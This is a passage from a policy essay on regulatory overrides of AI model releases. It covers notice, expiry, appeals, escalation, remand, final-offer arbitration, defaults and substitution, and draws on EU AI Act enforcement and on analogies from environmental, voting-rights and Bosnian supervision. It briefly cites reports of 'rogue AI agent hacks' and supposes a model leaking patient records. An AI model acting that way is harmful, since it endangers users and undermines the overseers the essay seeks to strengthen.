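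For some releases, advance notice could defeat the purpose of the order. If an overseer announces that it will block the publication of a model's weights in three weeks, the developer can publish them before then. A competitor could also use the time to collect a model's answers and train its own model on them. In those cases the overseer needs to order a temporary halt first and hear the developer's case immediately afterwards. When a model stays on the developer's own servers and the danger isn't immediate, there is much less reason to deny notice.

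### How long an order lasts

An expiry date on an override order makes the overseer look at the evidence again. Without one, the developer has to persuade officials to lift an order they may find safer to leave in place. An expiry date on each order doesn't limit how long the power itself lasts, and an overseer could keep its power indefinitely while each of its orders lasted only a month.

Under the Atlantic Council article's 30-day limit, Anthropic would have known from the start of the Fable 5 shutdown when the order had to end or be renewed, and could have told its customers. The limit would not have shortened the shutdown, since Anthropic restored access after 19 days.

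Both sides could exploit the 30-day limit. If the developer thinks the overseer has no more evidence, it may wait out the 30 days instead of repairing the model. An overseer that has two reports on the first day might use one to justify the order and save the other as "new evidence" for the renewal. A rule could prevent this withholding by requiring the overseer to disclose all the evidence it has when it makes the order, and by counting only later discoveries as new.

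A strict demand for new evidence could also let a 30-day order expire while the danger is unchanged, if the original evidence was strong and the developer has done nothing to fix the problem. It would be better to let the overseer renew an order when the developer hasn't fixed the stated problem, and require new evidence only when the developer has made a credible repair. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead have a different body decide on the extension. That guards against an overseer that doesn't want to admit a mistake, but the independent body they have in mind doesn't exist yet.

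### Reasons and appeal

Written reasons give the developer something specific to fix and help other developers predict the overseer's decisions. The AI Act requires reasons when the Commission demands access to a model, but Article 93 does not state a similar requirement. However, a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, which require an authority to state its grounds.

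Reasons can be useless if they only repeat the legal test. Detailed ones can also be dangerous, because a precise description of how somebody bypassed a model's safeguards tells others how to do it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an authority may classify the contents of a decision record but never the fact that it exists. The developer and an appeal body could then read the details, while the public would at least know that the overseer had acted and who was responsible. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the idea.)

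Developers need to be able to challenge the reasons for an override, and how useful an appeal is depends largely on its timing. If an appeal suspends the order, a developer with a dangerous model will appeal every time to keep it running. If the order stays in force and expires before the appeal is decided, no developer will win in time. An appeal against a 30-day order might have to finish within 10 days to be of much use.

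Developers can challenge Commission decisions at the EU's Court of Justice, but cases there commonly take years. A specialist panel could be faster, but it would need its own technical experts, and if it often compromised between the two sides, it could have a chilling effect of its own. It would be safer for the panel to decide only whether the order met its conditions, not how the developer should release the model.

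Appeals usually protect developers from excessive intervention. People whom a bad release might hurt need protection when the supervisor fails to intervene, but they often have no decision to appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing the supervisor's decisions not to act. However, a supervisor that has to justify every such decision could easily start intervening just to be safe. A more limited version under the AI Act could require the Commission to answer each qualified alert from the scientific panel in writing, including when it decides to do nothing.

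### Why mild steps need a credible threat

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the theory behind this kind of escalation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion, move to warnings and penalties if a company doesn't cooperate, and reserve a very severe measure, such as taking away its licence, for the rare company that responds to nothing else. If the company improves, the regulator should become milder again. Most cases are then settled by persuasion, but persuasion works only if the company believes the regulator would eventually use the severe measure.

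A sequence of escalating sanctions can become ineffective if the overseer is slightly less willing to escalate at each stage. Suppose the overseer starts with a warning and can escalate to an order, then a formal reprimand, then withdrawal of the model. A repair would cost the developer 10, and withdrawal would cost it 200. If the developer expects a 40% chance of each escalation, ignoring the warning carries a 6.4% chance of withdrawal (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) and an expected loss of 12.8, so the repair is worth making. If the chance of each escalation falls to 30%, the expected loss is only 5.4, and the developer does better to ignore the warning.

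Intermediate penalties help a good deal. If the reprimand came with a fine of 60, a developer in the second case would expect to lose another 5.4 (0.3 × 0.3 × 60), for a total of 10.8. That is just enough to make the repair worthwhile, even though the overseer is still reluctant to withdraw the model.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use the collapse of Credit Suisse to show the harm that can result when a supervisor leaves a power unused. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had raised concerns about the bank for years. It had broad powers and used many of them, but it never used the strongest. In March 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger powers and, in particular, that it had no power to fine banks.

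It isn't certain that FINMA should have acted earlier, because revoking the licence of a bank that large might have started the same panic. That risk is also why the threat wasn't very believable. A widely used AI model could put an overseer in a similar position, because once hospitals and software companies depend on a model, withdrawing it hurts them as well as the developer. An overseer can make more believable threats if it can restrict a single feature or group of users, or act before the model has spread. The AI Act's option to "restrict" a model is therefore probably more useful than recall.

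The EU also has a political reason to hesitate. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump warned the bloc of "a very big price". Researchers and campaign groups had written to the Commission arguing that the system's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. The Commission has spent four months requesting information, but a regulator that follows Ayres and Braithwaite would also begin there, so this doesn't show that it lacks the will to go further. Its response to any unsatisfactory answers from OpenAI or Anthropic will be better evidence.

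### The overseer's reliance on developers

Conditions based on facts and evidence only work if the overseer can establish the facts. The Commission knew about the summer's incidents largely because the companies disclosed them, and both had briefed it by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. The AI Office could not compel access at the time, but a developer can now be fined solely for obstructing an evaluation.

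On paper, the July regulation gives the Commission a strong right of access. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's employees can see, as well as the model's weights and the systems that run it. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch what the evaluators test and repair only those faults. But extra copies of the weights make theft more likely, and a theft would be harder to trace without logs. CCIA Europe listed model security among its concerns about the draft.

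The Commission may not have enough people to use this access well. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Christoph adds that few outside evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

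Many qualified experts have worked for a developer or would like to. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any contract the expert had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't have to reject the expert because of one. Banning experts with such contracts would protect better against bias, but it might leave the Commission with nobody who understands the model.

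Rosenbacke and colleagues expect their supervisor to have the same trouble. They would require a waiting period before staff move between the supervisor and the developer, declarations of interests, technical advice from outside the company, and a public record of any limit on the supervisor's access. They think these rules would reduce the supervisor's reliance on the developer and make it easier to see, but wouldn't make the supervisor fully independent.

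All participating developers would pay into a pool that funds the supervisor, so that no company pays the supervisor directly. This works better with many contributors than with few. If five developers paid equal shares, one could cut the budget by a fifth by leaving. A mandatory levy would be more secure, but it would need a law.

Some evidence can reach an overseer without passing through the developer's management. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for employees and contractors, and another for companies that build products on another company's model, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. Its general complaints tool is less useful because it excludes the obligations of general-purpose models and requires people to identify themselves. Companies that build on a model may see faults that its developer hasn't noticed or would prefer not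 to report. They may hesitate to complain because their own products depend on the developer, though a few may complain to gain an advantage. The AI Office can treat such a report as a reason to examine the model without treating it as proof.

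## Returning, selecting or replacing the decision

An overseer that has met every condition for acting against a release can send the plan back to the developer, choose between rival plans, let a default that nobody wants take effect, or write the terms itself. Its choice also affects later releases, because the parties will expect the same treatment when they negotiate over the next model.

### Remand

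A remand sends a decision back to its maker with reasons. American courts do this when they review government agencies' decisions. If a court finds that an agency ignored important evidence, it normally explains the fault and requires the agency to decide again, rather than writing a better rule itself.

For an AI release, the overseer would pause the launch, list the decision's faults in writing, and set a date for a new decision. The developer could add safeguards, narrow access, or keep its plan and defend it better. The overseer would then check only whether the new decision deals with the listed faults.

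When a court remands a decision, the original decision-maker may reach the same result or a different one. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court sent back an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission because the Commission had misread earlier court decisions. The Commission reached the same result for different reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. But Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in *To the Chevron Station* (1990) that challengers won major changes in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back.

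The main advantage of a remand is that nobody can use it to avoid deciding. If the safety staff want 60 on the 0–100 release scale and the product staff want 30, a referral will get them a list of faults, not a number, and they will have to negotiate again with the launch on hold. The delay usually hurts the product staff more, which strengthens the safety staff's bargaining position. The overseer's reasons matter as much as the pause, and the June order against Fable 5 was issued without any.

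Returning a decision may lead to endless rounds of revision, though. Between 2004 and 2019, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia sent back the Federal Communications Commission's media ownership rules, in whole or in part, four times. The dispute ended only in 2021, when the Supreme Court sided with the Commission. An AI deployment decision could go back and forth in the same way if the developer makes only cosmetic changes or the overseer finds a new fault each time.

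Suppose a cosmetic revision costs the developer 1 and has a 40% chance of approval, while a real repair costs 10 and has a 90% chance. Each round of review costs another 2 in delay, and the developer keeps trying until it succeeds. Cosmetic revisions then cost 3/0.4 = 7.5 on average and real repairs cost 12/0.9 = 13.3, so the developer will choose the cosmetic ones. If the overseer gets better at spotting cosmetic revisions and approves only 20% of them, their average cost rises to 15 and the real repair is cheaper. Longer delays can also make the real repair cheaper, but with cosmetic approval still at 40%, the delay would have to cost the developer more than 6.2 per round.

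Courts sometimes leave a faulty rule in force while the agency reconsiders it, because removing it would be too disruptive. An overseer might do the same for a model that hospitals already use. But then another round would not delay the developer, who would have even less reason to make the repair.

The US Clean Air Act has useful rules against drift. States write plans for meeting national air-quality standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves them. If an existing plan turns out to be inadequate, the EPA must publish its findings and may give the state up to 18 months to revise it, according to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The EPA can also approve a revision based on a state's promise to adopt specific measures within a year. If the state breaks the promise, the approval becomes a disapproval.

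An AI overseer would need much shorter deadlines, but it could use conditional approval to spare a developer another full round of review over a small fault. It should also have to raise every fault it knows of in the first round. If the developer returns twice with the same fault, sending the decision back a third time is unlikely to help.

### Final-offer selection

In final-offer selection, each side submits a proposal and the overseer must choose one of them unchanged. Carl Stevens suggested the idea in the 1960s as a remedy for the chilling effect, as Ashenfelter and Bloom recount. Because the overseer can't split the difference, neither side gains by exaggerating to shift the midpoint. Each side should instead fear losing to a more reasonable proposal, so the two proposals should move closer together.

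They do move closer, but the theory predicts they will stop well short of meeting. Let *p* be the product staff's proposal, *s* the safety staff's higher one, and *m* the midpoint between them. The overseer picks whichever is closer to its own view, so the safety staff win if that view is above *m*. Neither side knows the overseer's view exactly. F(m) is the chance that this view lies below *m*, and f(m) is the height of its probability curve at *m*.

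If the safety staff raise *s* by a small amount, say one point, they gain a point whenever they win, which has probability 1 − F(m). But the midpoint rises by half a point, so their chance of winning falls by about f(m)/2, and each lost win costs them *s* − *p*. They stop raising their proposal when the gain equals the loss:

1 − F(m) = (s − p) × f(m)/2

By the same reasoning, the product staff stop lowering theirs when

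F(m) = (s − p) × f(m)/2

Both equations can hold only if F(m) is ½, which puts the midpoint at the median of the overseer's possible views. The gap is then

s − p = 1/f(m)

Gibbons (1988) sets out this derivation in *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration* for two sides that care only about the average result. A bell curve's height at its centre is 1/(σ√(2π)), and the gap between the proposals is the reciprocal, σ√(2π), or about 2.5σ. If the expected view is 50 and σ is 10, the product staff propose about 37.5 and the safety staff about 62.5, a gap of about 25 points.

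Neither side gains by changing its position alone. If the safety staff came down to 56, they would win 63% of the time, and if they went up to 70, they would win only 35% of the time. In both cases, the average ruling would fall from 50 to about 49.

Brams and Merrill (1983, *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*) found that the gap between the two proposals is at least two standard deviations for most common distributions, and doubted that the procedure could achieve its purpose. In the example, the overseer's own view falls between the two proposals 79% of the time, so the overseer has to impose something more extreme than it thinks right. Its ruling differs from its own view by 6.6 points on average.

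Risk aversion narrows the gap, because a cautious side will settle for a smaller win in return for a better chance of winning. If both sides have the same risk aversion *a* as defined earlier, the gap becomes

s − p = (1/a) × ln(1 + aσ√(2π))

With σ = 10 and the same mild caution as before (a = 0.02), the proposals are about 20 points apart. *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants* (Armstrong, 2004) works through a case with much more cautious sides, which gives a gap of 12.6 points on the release scale. If only one side is cautious, it makes the milder proposal and so wins more often.

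The procedure may not produce many more settlements. With the mild caution above, the contract zone is about 2 points wide, the same as when the overseer imposes its own view. Armstrong's more cautious sides would have a zone of 3.8 points, compared with 10 if the overseer could impose any terms. Farber's *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* also found that making the overseer less predictable widens the contract zone but pushes the final offers further apart, so cases that don't settle end in more extreme rulings.

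Final-offer arbitration gets more information out of the parties than conventional arbitration, where the arbitrator may set any terms. *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution* (Kong, Silveira and Tang, 2021) compares the two using New Jersey police and firefighter disputes. It estimates that the gap between the two sides' offers is more than twice as large under conventional arbitration, and that final offers give the arbitrator information more than twice as precise. The choice of procedure had a small effect on how many disputes settled. Conventional awards still came closer to the fair wage, because being free to choose any figure helped the arbitrator more than the extra information did.

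Losing outright can also harm the loser's later work. Mas (2006), in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, compared New Jersey towns after final-offer rulings. Police who had won solved 12% more crimes by arrest in the following months than police who had lost. The drop after a loss was larger when the award was further below the union's demand. A safety team that loses a ruling outright may likewise put less effort into monitoring the release.

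### Two unsafe plans

A pay arbitrator who has to choose between two poor offers will overpay or underpay some police officers for a couple of years. An AI overseer could have to approve a dangerous release. Suppose anything below 70 puts outsiders at serious risk, and a strict overseer is expected to favour 80. With σ = 10, the proposals will be 67.5 and 92.5. An overseer who thinks 78 is right would have to choose 67.5, the closer proposal.

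A floor would help. If the overseer could reject any plan below 70, the product staff would have to propose one at 70 or above. But somebody has to set the floor correctly, and the correct level may be what is in dispute.

When an Australian arbitration panel decides what digital platforms pay for news, the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (AustLII, 2010) requires it to accept one of the two final offers unless it considers both highly likely to seriously harm news coverage or consumers. In that case it adjusts the more reasonable offer. "Highly likely" is too demanding a test for an AI release that has, say, a 5% chance of causing a disaster. But if the panel adjusts offers often, the parties will start bargaining over the adjustment, and the chilling effect will return.

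*Interest Arbitration Impasse Rates* (Ricketson, 2013) describes a version in which the arbitrator may also choose a third proposal, the recommendation of a neutral fact-finder. An independent testing body could act as the fact-finder for an AI release if it knew enough about the model to write a workable plan.

*Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, by Brams and Merrill, proposes changing the rule. If the overseer's view lies between the two proposals, the overseer picks the closer one. If its view lies outside them, the overseer imposes that view. When the overseer turns out to be stricter than the safety staff, the staff lose nothing by having been moderate, since they get the stricter terms anyway. In theory, both proposals converge on the median. In 2004, Armstrong knew of no case where anyone had used such alternatives.

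All these versions need two sides with competing proposals, ideally about a single number. A release plan covers customers, safeguards, monitoring and dates, so a side could attach one bad term to an otherwise attractive package. Choosing issue by issue avoids that but may combine safeguards that don't work together. If everyone at the developer supports the same plan, there may be no rival plan, and a developer asked to supply two could make the second one terrible.

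Britain keeps the procedure as a last resort. Under the digital markets part of its 2024 competition law, the regulator can demand final offers on payment only from a company that has breached an order to trade on fair terms, and only if its other powers couldn't fix the problem in a reasonable time. That limits how often companies can use the procedure to avoid negotiating.

### An unattractive default

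An overseer can also leave the parties to write the plan but announce in advance what will happen if they don't submit an adequate one by a deadline, choosing an outcome that every party would like to avoid.

The Clean Air Act uses a federal plan as the default when a state fails to produce an adequate plan of its own. The state loses control over which factories and power stations have to cut their emissions, and the companies may face stricter or more expensive limits. The U.S. Code sets this clock:

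| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The EPA checks that a state's plan is complete | 60 days from receipt; if it makes no finding within 6 months, the plan counts as complete |
| The EPA approves or disapproves the plan | 12 months after that |
| The EPA issues a federal plan | 2 years after disapproving the state's plan or finding it missing or incomplete, unless it approves a corrected one first |

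A state can also replace a federal plan that is already in force. Arkansas replaced one on haze in national parks and wilderness areas, as the EPA recounts in the Federal Register (2019). The state's own original plan was due in December 2007 and arrived in September 2008. The EPA rejected parts of it in March 2012, and in September 2016 issued federal limits for several power stations and a paper mill. The state and the power companies objected. Arkansas then wrote replacements in stages, and the EPA approved the main ones in February 2018 and September 2019. In 2021 the EPA withdrew the last part of the federal plan, which covered the paper mill.

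The default did get Arkansas to produce its own plan. Three power companies signed agreements to limit their emissions, according to *EPA Proposed Approval of State Haze Plan*, from the state's environment department (ADEQ). An Arkansas official quoted by EPA (2019) put the savings for electricity customers at over $2 billion. That figure is uncertain, because the companies had said the federal plan would cost them billions while the EPA's own estimate was far lower, as Arkansas Online reported.

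It's less clear that the state made a better decision. The federal plan limited sulphur dioxide from the large Independence power station, while the state concluded in its replacement plan that no further sulphur controls were needed there. The presidency changed hands in January 2017, and within three months the EPA agreed to reconsider parts of the federal plan. Arkansas may have gained as much from waiting for a friendlier overseer as from writing a good plan.

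The EPA also missed its own deadline by two and a half years. If an overseer has to write the default from scratch, the default is only as credible as the overseer's ability to write it. An AI overseer should therefore settle the default beforehand. For example, the model might stay limited to its existing customers while the developer pays outside evaluators to take over the testing. The product staff would lose sales, and the safety staff would lose control of work they would rather do themselves.

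A default can bring many parties together quickly. In February 2013 the EPA proposed limits on nitrogen oxides from the Navajo Generating Station, a coal-fired plant in Arizona. The parties first met in March to work on an alternative, according to the Navajo Times' *Agreement would end coal use at NGS*. Seven parties signed the agreement, including the Navajo Nation, the plant's operator, the federal Interior Department and two environmental groups, according to the department's *Historic Agreement Reached for Navajo Generating Station*. By October the EPA had proposed to adopt their plan. Its final rule capped the plant's emissions over 2009–2044 and gave the operator several ways to comply, according to the EPA's *Best Available Retrofit Technology (BART) for Navajo Generating Station, Navajo Nation* (2014).

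Ben Shelly, then president of the Navajo Nation, told Power Magazine that the compromise might hurt the tribe's economy but was better than a possible complete shutdown in 2019. That is how an unattractive default is supposed to work. (The owners closed the plant in 2019 anyway, because it no longer made economic sense.)

The default's strictness and its unpleasantness have different effects. Suppose the default is equivalent to a release at 80, plus trouble worth 10 points to each side. Both sides then prefer any agreement between 70 and 90 to the default. If the trouble is worth 20 points, the range widens to 60–100, which makes agreement easier but now includes some unsafe agreements. The overseer therefore has to check the plan as well as set the deadline, as the EPA does.

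The method fails if one side likes the default. For example, safety staff who would be happy with no release have no reason to negotiate if the default is an indefinite pause. A developer may also avoid a country's overseer by withholding its model from that country. The Australian government decided to charge platforms that leave the news market, according to Capital Brief's *Tech giants to face fees for ditching Australian news*, but a similar charge on an AI developer would be hard to justify if the overseer's main concern was that the model was unsafe.

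### Substitution

In June, the US government itself came close to writing the terms of a release when it decided which organisations could use Mythos 5 again.

Substitution is fast and gives everyone a definite answer, but it creates the most dependence on the overseer. An overseer that knows less about the model than the developer may also write poor terms.

Substitution is justified when a pause would come too late or do serious harm itself, and the developer can't or won't produce adequate terms in time. Suppose hospitals rely on a model that has started to leak patients' records. Switching it off could delay treatment, but leaving it on exposes more records every hour. If the developer has no workable plan, the overseer has to decide which functions stay on. The threat of irreversible harm doesn't justify substitution on its own. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, for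 example, the overseer can pause publication and return the plan to the developer for reconsideration.

The choice between remand and substitution depends on how much harm waiting does. Suppose a remand would take 30 days and each day that the model keeps running does 1 unit of harm, for a total of 30. If the overseer's terms would be worse than the developer's by 20 units, substitution is the better choice. But if the overseer can pause the model, and the pause does only 0.5 units of harm a day, the total falls to 15 and remand is better. Any loss from dependency on the overseer counts further against substitution.

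The overseer can limit that loss by making its terms temporary. The terms might lapse as soon as the overseer approves a plan from the developer, as the federal plan did in Arkansas. Bosnia's interim measures were meant to work the same way. But Arkansas could write a replacement by itself and knew what the EPA would check, while Bosnia's leaders could block one another. A single developer is more like Arkansas, but several developers negotiating a common standard are closer to Bosnia's leaders, and terms imposed on them could last much longer than intended.

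| Form | Urgency | Reversibility | Number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remand | Low, or high if the overseer can pause the release | Suits irreversible releases only if the pause comes first | Works best with one developer |
| Final-offer selection | Moderate: both sides need time to prepare a plan | Suits reversible decisions, or plans that all meet a safety floor | Two sides with opposing proposals |
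| Unattractive default | Low to moderate, with a fixed deadline | Suits irreversible releases if the default is itself safe | One or many, if all of them dislike the default |
| Substitution | High: no time for the developer to decide again | Suits irreversible harm that a pause can't prevent | Any number, but a single developer can replace the terms more easily |

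## Limiting and withdrawing the overseer's role

An overseer can handle every case well and still see the same developers return with each new model. To discourage that, it can explain its decisions so that other developers can use them, and make it harder to refer disputes. It can also step back once developers manage without it.

### Making referral harder

Under an exhaustion rule, the parties must finish their own review before the overseer will hear them. In a dispute over a release, the safety staff and the product staff might each have to write down their final position, the evidence for it and the compromises they have offered. The overseer can also charge a fee for a referral or make the parties wait. In Bolton and Katok's bargaining games, bringing in an arbitrator increased the number of disputes, but by about half as much when arbitration cost the players more.

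But a charge deters people according to what they can afford, whatever the strength of their case. In 2013 Britain began charging workers up to £1,200 to take an employer to a tribunal, and claims fell by about two-thirds. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded. The share fell, as the UK Supreme Court noted when it struck down the fees in 2017. (From 2014 workers also had to contact a conciliation service first, which may explain part of the drop in claims.)

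A $1 million charge would hardly matter to a developer with a large product waiting to launch, but it would stop a small company that builds on somebody else's model and has found a fault in it. Scaling the charge to revenue would reduce this disparity.

Refunding the charge only when a complaint proves correct leaves reasonable and nuisance complaints with nearly the same expected cost. Someone who sees a 20% chance that a model is dangerous ought to speak up, but would lose the money 80% of the time, while someone making a nuisance complaint with a 2% chance of being right would lose it 98% of the time. It would be better to refund any complaint that was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge developers' decisions by the same standard, so that nobody is condemned for a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

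Exhaustion rules have a different weakness, in that the party accused of wrongdoing often runs the procedure. A 1996 law requires American prisoners to use the prison's own complaints system before they can sue over conditions, and a prisoner who misses the system's deadline can lose the right to sue. The law also made filing more expensive. Margo Schlanger, a law professor, found in *Inmate Litigation* (2003) that prisoners' lawsuits fell by 43% between 1995 and 2001, while the number of people incarcerated grew by 23%. She concluded that even sound cases had become harder to bring and to win.

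A developer could keep an engineer's warning "under review" until after the launch. A time limit would prevent this if the internal review counted as finished once the limit passed. Warnings of serious danger should probably have a separate route with no fee and no waiting period. Staff who just want an argument settled will then be tempted to call it a danger, but the overseer can investigate only the alleged danger and send the rest of the argument back.

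### Reasons that others can use

Suppose an overseer raises the restrictions on a model from 30 to 60 on the release scale. If it publishes only the number, the next developer's safety staff can say that the model's hacking ability was the cause, while the product staff blame weak monitoring. If the overseer also explains that it would have accepted 45 had the developer monitored every account, a similar developer that does monitor every account can expect about 45 to be acceptable, and its staff can agree on a level without referring the decision to the overseer.

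When the criteria are secret, only the overseer can apply them. The US tax authority used to send taxpayers private letters answering their questions about planned transactions. Critics complained that the letters had become secret law, known mainly to the tax lawyers who had collected them. In 1976 Congress made the authority publish the letters with identifying details removed. Taxpayers can't cite someone else's letter as precedent, but their advisers read the letters to predict how the authority will treat similar transactions.

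American review of AI models, with its classified benchmark and unexplained June order, is closer to the old tax system. A company whose model is slightly stronger than Fable can't work out for itself whether it may deploy the model, so it has to ask officials each time. Anthropic has an advantage over a newcomer because it knows what it negotiated.

Some details will have to stay secret, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow this only for a stated reason and a stated period. The arguments the overseer rejected are also worth publishing. In his EUISS paper, Szewczyk wanted formal hearings in Bosnia partly so that the public could later judge a decision against what each side had said.

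The main objection to precedent is that developers may compare a new model with an old case instead of finding out what the new model can do. A ruling about a chatbot may be a poor guide to an agent that works unsupervised for days. The overseer can reduce this risk by stating which facts about the model each decision depended on, and by withdrawing reasons that no longer apply.

### Earning an exit: the Voting Rights Act

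From 1965 to 2013, parts of the United States with a history of racial discrimination in voting needed federal permission to change their election rules. A change had no legal force until the state or county showed the Attorney General or a federal court in Washington that it was not discriminatory. This requirement, called "preclearance", was prior approval rather than an override. The law also let places earn an exemption.

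The Department of Justice's *Section 4 Of The Voting Rights Act* sets out the exit rules that took effect in August 1984. A jurisdiction had to convince a court that for the past ten years it had:

- used no literacy test or similar device to discriminate
- submitted every voting change for review before using it
- had no change rejected
- lost no lawsuit over voting discrimination, and settled none by giving up a discriminatory practice
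- needed no federal examiners to register its voters

It also had to show that it had made constructive efforts to help minorities vote. For ten years after it left, the court could reopen the case and restore supervision.

The department lists 42 exits under these rules. The first came in 1997, thirteen years after the rules took effect, and by June 2009 there had been 18, all in Virginia. The Supreme Court then ruled that any public body that had to submit its voting changes could apply to leave, and 24 more followed in the next four years.

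Fourteen of those 24 were also in Virginia, and were counties and cities of the kind that had already been leaving, so wider eligibility doesn't explain the whole increase. *The Bailout Bait and Switch* (von Spakovsky, 2011) argues that the department had opposed exits for decades and changed course only to persuade the courts that the law was still constitutional. Von Spakovsky was a critic of the law, but the timing fits. If he is right, a jurisdiction's chance of leaving depended on the overseer's interests as well as on its own record.

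The conditions were also hard for large jurisdictions to meet, because they applied to every town and school district within them. When Merced County in California left in 2012, about 84 other public bodies had to qualify with it. If each of the 85 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disqualifying event in any year, the chance that none would have one in ten years was 43%. An AI developer with dozens of products would face the same difficulty if a fault in any one of them restarted the qualifying period for all.

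A clean record can also mislead. A county that never proposed anything the Attorney General might reject would have passed, even if it had only learned to guess what he wanted. The ten years after exit were a better test, because the county then made its own decisions while the court could still step in.

### What happened after 2013

In June 2013 the Supreme Court released all the remaining places at once when it struck down, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the formula that selected which places needed preclearance. The court did not rule on preclearance itself, according to the Department of Justice's *Jurisdictions Previously Covered By Section 5*, so the power still exists, but the formula no longer subjects any place to it.

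Texas announced the same day that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had refused to clear the year before. North Carolina, where preclearance had covered some counties, passed a broad set of voting restrictions within weeks. After three years of litigation, federal appeals courts ruled against both laws in 2016, finding that the Texas law had a discriminatory effect and that North Carolina had discriminated on purpose. Preclearance was meant to prevent this delay. In testimony on the history of the Voting Rights Act, the Department of Justice said that suing over one practice at a time gives the "advantage of time and inertia" to the places that discriminate.

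Texas had complied without becoming dependent on its overseer, because it had wanted its law all along. Similarly, withdrawing an AI overseer is most dangerous when the developer never agreed with the restrictions, and a long period of compliance will not show whether it did.

The 42 jurisdictions that left under the 1984 rules had each produced evidence about their own conduct. But the 2013 ruling released jurisdictions regardless of their records, and without the ten-year period in which a court could restore supervision.

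### Suspending the power: Brčko

Both of Bosnia's entities claimed the Brčko area after the war. An international tribunal made it a self-governing district with a single multi-ethnic government, in which neither entity may exercise authority. From 1997 a foreign supervisor could issue orders there that overrode any conflicting law.

According to Crisis Group, foreign governments judged in 2009 that the district's institutions were working, the main condition for ending supervision. OHR's *Supervisory orders* lists no order between August 2010 and 31 August 2012, the day the supervisor, Roderick Moore, suspended his functions. In effect, the district had a two-year trial without orders before the formal suspension.

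In *A Message from Supervisor Roderick Moore to the People of Brcko*, Moore (2012) told residents that his team would no longer watch government sessions, issue orders, mediate or "step in to correct problems". He kept all his legal authority but did not expect to need it. He also gave the district the right to interpret and amend legal acts that earlier supervisors had imposed (OHR, *Brčko Supervisor Roderick Moore Suspends Functions*, 2012). The OHR then put the old orders and letters on a public website.

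Only four of the more than 140 entries on the OHR's list date from after the suspension. Three, from 2014, lifted old bans on individuals. The fourth is the only new intervention by order in 14 years. In October 2024 a local court found that the 2020 appointment of the district's police chief had violated the Statute, the district's basic law. OHR's *Supervisory Order on Implementation of the Appellate Court of Brcko District* (2024) kept the chief in his job until someone replaced him. Louis Crishock, by then the supervisor, was worried about ongoing corruption investigations, and a new appointment would take time because local elections had just taken place. He accepted the court's ruling and wrote that the order did not affect the suspension.

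This was a narrow use of a very broad power. But Moore had set no conditions for using it again, and Crishock did not have to show that the district's own institutions could not fill the gap.

The supervisor has also been more active than the number of orders suggests. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) says that in October 2025 he brought local leaders together with EU and OHR officials to discuss two laws on public administration, and that they agreed on most of the disputed points. This was close to the mediation that Moore had said would stop.

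A dispute over a building shows how the reserve power affects politics. Avaz's *OHR o tzv. "Srpskoj kući" u Brčkom* reported that the government of Republika Srpska, through its catering service, paid 36 million marks (about €18 million) for an unused casino hotel in Brčko, named it "Serb House" and moved some of its offices there. According to RTV SLON's *Bećirović*, Denis Bećirović, a member of Bosnia's presidency, asked Crishock to suspend the decision and annul any local acts that had helped it.

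Crishock wrote letters but issued no order. When his office was asked about claims of a breach, it said that only the tribunal and its presiding arbitrator could find one, according to Avaz's *Krišok*. In March 2026 Brčko's Serb, Croat and Bosniak leaders jointly declared that the district could settle matters within its powers by itself. The appeal to the reserve power came from a national politician, while these local leaders, who would have to live with the result, wanted room to settle the dispute. It was still unresolved in mid-April.

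On 2 December 2026 all 24 members of the district assembly who voted backed a change to the Statute, intended to get budgets passed on time. It was the first change to the Statute that local politicians had agreed on. Oslobođenje's *Brčko distrikt prvi put nakon 25 godina mijenja Statut, postignut dogovor* (2026) calls it the first change in 25 years, but a supervisor amended the Statute by order in 2009. The vote was only a first reading, on a fairly technical subject, and it came 14 years after the suspension.

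Brčko has done better than the central state, where leaders agreed on little when the High Representative held back. One possible reason is that foreign governments assessed Brčko's institutions before the supervisor stepped back. Another is that Brčko is one small district with a working government, while the state's leaders disagree about whether they want a state at all. A single comparison can't separate these explanations.

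A dormant override also has little effect on bargaining. If a developer's leadership would choose 30 on the release scale and the overseer would choose 60, a 5% chance of intervention raises the expected result only to 31.5. Staff therefore have little reason to wait for the overseer, but the override also does little to help the safety staff.

### Expiry and renewal

If the override itself expires, legislators have to decide whether anybody still needs it. Congress did this four times with preclearance:

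| Decision | Length | Newest voting data in the formula | Age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted 1965 | 5 years | 1964 | 1 year |
| Renewed 1970 | 5 years | 1968 | 2 years |
| Renewed 1975 | 7 years | 1972 | 3 years |
| Renewed 1982 | 25 years | 1972 | 10 years |
| Renewed 2006 | 25 years | 1972 | 34 years |

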